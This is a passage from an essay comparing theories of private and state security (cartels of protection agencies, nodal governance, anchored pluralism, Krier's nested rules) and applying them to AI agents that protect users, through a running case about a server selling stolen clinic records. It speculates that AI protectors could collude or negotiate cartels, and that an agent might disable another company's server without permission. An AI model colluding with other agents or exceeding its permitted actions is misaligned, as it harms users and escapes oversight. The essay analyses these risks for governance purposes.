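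In *Conflict, Cooperation and Competition in Anarchy*, Cowen and Sutter (2005) accept that a cartel is harder to organise than a system of arbitration, but they think the difference is small. The agencies already need rules about who belongs, who can act as a judge and what happens to members who ignore a ruling. If a new agency called Young Guns enters the market and the others refuse to arbitrate with it, it has to fight or give way in every dispute, and it loses customers either way. A member that made a separate peace with Young Guns would risk expulsion and might lose customers for backing down, whereas cheating on a price agreement attracts customers.

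Cowen and Sutter's best example comes from American college sport. Colleges set up the National Collegiate Athletic Association in the early 1900s to make football less violent. Doing so required common rules and a way to punish those who broke them. The association later used the same power to make and enforce rules to limit what colleges could give their athletes.

They also cite the existence of governments all over the world, but this is weak evidence about this mechanism, since a government can begin with a conquest as well as with a cartel. Today's private police don't settle the argument either. As an essay in Cato Unbound (2015) points out, San Francisco's private police can't extract money by violence because they operate under a state, and nobody knows how they would behave without one.

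Robin Hanson's *Law as a Regulated Private Good* (2000) proposes a compromise. People would choose private enforcers, private courts and even their own law, while the government would only defend the country and break up cartels. Hanson thinks collusion may be unlikely but would do so much harm that most people won't accept a fully private system. Under his plan, the government would take no position on the clinic's server unless the agencies were colluding. He admits that the government would stay within those limits only as long as the public insisted on it.

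### Would AI protectors compete, merge or collude?

Caplan listed the features that make a network strong enough to enforce a cartel. AI protectors would have most of these features, although Caplan thought companies protecting people from ordinary crime would mostly lack them.

He expected agencies in Los Angeles to have few dealings with agencies in Boston because most crime is local, but online fraud isn't. He also expected disputes to be rare and all different, so that two agencies could deal with each one themselves, whereas AI agents may exchange millions of nearly identical warnings a day. That is closer to his example of a strong network, the Visa card system, whose central computer handles payments more cheaply than any one bank could. AI protectors might similarly depend on a shared list of suspicious accounts, and a network could check its members' logs to see whether they were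 still dealing with a company it had expelled.

However, the more an agent can do alone, the less it loses if it is expelled. A bank expelled from Visa can't issue Visa cards, but an agent cut off from shared warnings could still hold a large payment until its user's daughter confirmed it.

AI could also make a central network less necessary. If each of 20 agencies wanted a separate contract with every other, they would need 20 × 19 ÷ 2 = 190 contracts. Human lawyers might take months to negotiate them, but AI agents could perhaps finish in an afternoon, which makes Friedman's patchwork of private agreements more practical. However, the agents could negotiate a cartel just as quickly.

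Protectors could also merge without any of the brands disappearing. Suppose the 20 suppliers rent their models from three companies. Customers still see 20 competitors, but one model company can change the behaviour of about a third of the agents by changing its terms, without the suppliers' agreement. A regulator who wanted real competition would have to count models and arbitration services as well as brands.

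It seems fairly clear that collusion is a greater danger among AI protectors than among human guards, though putting a percentage on my guess would be falsely precise.

 

If the clinic's agent and the public system ran on the same model, they might settle the server dispute in seconds. Their agreement would be poor evidence that they were right, because both could have made the same mistake about who owned the server.

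### A network with no fixed centre

Johnston and Shearing's book *Governing Security* (2003) builds on Shearing's view that a society can have several guarantors of peace. Johnston and Shearing call each one a node, whether it is the police, an insurer or a residents' group. Each node has its own aims, knowledge and resources, and can both direct other nodes and be directed by them. In their theory of nodal governance, the state is one node or several, and researchers should find out who is in charge in each place instead of assuming it is the state.

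Plenty of evidence supports this as a description. *Privatisation, Pluralisation and the Globalisation of Policing* (Stenning and Shearing, 2015) gives the example of FIFA, the world football association, which requires countries hosting the World Cup to provide policing that meets its requirements. In effect, a private body is giving orders to a state. Private bodies can also influence states through ideas. Shipping companies set up the Thames River Police in 1798, and it helped to inspire London's public force three decades later.

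Johnston and Shearing also think that networks can govern well, because local people often know more about their problems than officials do. In the late 1990s, Shearing helped residents of Zwelethemba, a poor South African township, set up peace committees. The committees had no power to use force. They brought together the people involved in a dispute and asked what would stop it from happening again. Funders paid a committee for each meeting that followed an agreed code, and part of the money went to local projects.

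Poor communities can't take much part in a network if they have nothing to spend. Shearing and his colleagues therefore proposed giving them public money for security and letting them choose how to use it. At £20 a head, a district of 10,000 people would have £200,000, which it could spend on extra police hours, street lighting or an AI agent for every household. Unlike vouchers for individual agents, a shared budget could also pay for things that no household would buy alone, such as someone to represent the district when protectors disagree.

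In 1999, the Patten Commission on policing in Northern Ireland, which included Shearing, recommended a version of this. District councils would have the power to raise a small local tax and buy extra services from the police, other public bodies or private companies. Critics feared that the money would end up with paramilitary groups, and the government left the power out of its legislation.

That fear points to the general difficulty of deciding who speaks for a community. Local control can also be hard on outsiders. *Problematizing the Governance of Private Policing Post-9/11* (Singh and Kempa, 2012) describes how businesses in Toronto's Chinatown hired guards in 2008, partly to remove beggars and homeless people from shopfronts and public pavements. A district could spend its budget on the same thing. The equivalent for AI would be a local agent that blocked every caller with an unfamiliar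 accent.

A network might handle the clinic's dispute rather well. The clinic and the public system see two options, but the company that owns the server has a third. It could copy the server's contents and then disconnect it from the internet. This would stop the sales and keep much of the evidence, and the company wouldn't have to break into anything. The public system might still object, because it would lose its chance to watch the criminals connect.

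If it did, the network would have no obvious way to end the argument. Another 100 records go on sale every hour, so delay favours whoever wants the server left on. The patients have the most to lose but may not be part of the discussion. Johnston and Shearing's budgets could pay for someone to represent them, but only if somebody, in practice usually a state, had first collected taxes and decided how much each district should get.

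### The state as anchor

Loader and Walker build on this last point in *Civilizing Security* (2007). They accept that many bodies provide security and don't want the police to do everything. But they argue that a democratic state should have final responsibility for sharing out protection, setting limits on the protectors and making them give public reasons for what they do. They call this idea anchored pluralism.

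Loader and Walker argue that feeling secure depends partly on belonging to a society that would treat an attack on you as its own concern. A woman with a good lock may still be afraid if she thinks nobody would come when she called. Private protection can't easily supply this sense of belonging, and may weaken it if people come to see their neighbours mainly as risks. Loader and Walker therefore see security as something people produce together, and think a state is best placed to organise it.

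Loader and Walker take the case against the state seriously. A state can meddle in people's lives, favour powerful groups, impose one culture on everyone, or know too little to do the job. Singh and Kempa call the history of public policing "a rather woeful one of abuse of authority". Loader and Walker answer that people should improve and restrain such a state, because the weak would still need someone to protect them from the strong if others took over its work. This argument is persuasive where courts and elections work. It offers much less to people whose police are the main threat to them, and who may need private protection long before anyone reforms the state.

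A weak state can order the clinic to wait, but if it has no investigators to use the evidence, the clinic gives up £48,000 for nothing. The order might also have no effect on a server in another country.

Even in a strong state, government agencies may disagree. Stenning and Shearing point out that governments have split policing among specialised agencies for borders, organised crime, corruption and national security, many of which answer to different boards. The police might want the clinic's server on for a day, an intelligence agency might want it on for six months, and a privacy regulator might want it off at once. Giving the state final responsibility does little to settle such disagreements unless one office can overrule the rest.

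That office would also have to act quickly, which governments have rarely done with private security. According to Singh and Kempa, some countries, including the United Kingdom, went a long time without a law specific to the industry. Ontario made no significant change to its rules between 1966 and 2005. The newer laws mostly cover licences, training, uniforms, the use of force and complaints. They can define what a guard may do, but they include no procedure for settling a disagreement between a guard and a police officer about what to do next.

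A democratic state could write a rule for the clinic's case in advance. The clinic's agent would have to report the server and leave it alone, as hacking laws in many countries already require. An official would have perhaps an hour to order the server disconnected or explain why it should stay on, and a judge could review the order the same day. If the official missed the deadline, the hosting company would copy the machine and disconnect it. The clinic would receive compensation for any longer wait, as Nozick's argument also requires.

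The judge matters most when the state is biased. Suppose the thieves work for the government's intelligence service and the clinic treats opposition politicians. Officials could then call the server "evidence" just to keep it running. A private agent that could show the judge its own records would make this harder, which is a reason to keep several protectors even when the state has the final say.

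### Krier's nested layers

Krier gives both the market and the state a role. He compares the rules for an AI agent to a set of Russian dolls. The largest doll is the law, which the state enforces and no agent may break. Inside it are the terms of the company that provides the agent, and users who dislike those terms can switch to another company. The smallest doll is the user's own wishes, which the agent should follow as loyally as it can within the limits set by the other two.

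Each layer could stop the clinic's agent from disabling the server. The law might forbid it. If it didn't, the supplier might, since it wouldn't want to be sued for breaking an innocent company's machine. The clinic's wishes would decide only if both allowed it. This clearly ranks the instructions given to one agent, but it works less well between two protectors, because the clinic's agent and the public system could both obey the law and still disagree.

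Krier relies on bargaining to settle disagreements of that kind, with courts to enforce the result. If the clinic has the right to disable the server, the public system can offer it anything between £48,000 and £150,000 to wait, and both will be better off. If the public system has the right to keep the server on, the clinic would have to offer more than £150,000 to get it disabled, which it won't do. The server stays on either way, but the clinic gets paid only in the first case. Krier accepts that bargaining can't decide who should have the right in the first place, and leaves that to existing law and democratic politics.

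The clinic and the public system would also struggle to agree on a payment, because neither can make this bargain with anyone else and so there is no market price. The clinic could claim that waiting would cost it £140,000, and nobody would have time to check. A daily rate for victims who wait, set by law beforehand, would avoid some of this haggling, though it would pay some of them too much and others too little.

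Krier's state would be much smaller than Loader and Walker's. It would define rights, enforce contracts and keep the peace, while agents settled most other conflicts. He would leave catastrophic threats to the state alone, because nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a pathogen. The night-watchman proposal would similarly leave these threats to a guardian AI.

If the clinic's agent found instructions on the server for making a virus, it would therefore have to tell the state and do nothing else. The state would still have to work out whether to shut the server down. Leaving it on might lead investigators to the people who wanted the virus, or it might let one more of them download the file. The state would also have a reason to call lesser threats catastrophic, because it could then overrule everyone without paying.

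Krier acknowledges that no outside power can make a government keep its promises. The government could promise the clinic £48,000 to wait and then refuse to pay. He hopes that public records and automated audits would make breaking such a promise embarrassing, and he suggests automated escrow for agreements that would cost too much to enforce in court. The public system could deposit the money with a third party before the clinic's agent agreed to wait. This would protect the clinic if the government forgot to pay, but not if it was willing to seize the deposit.
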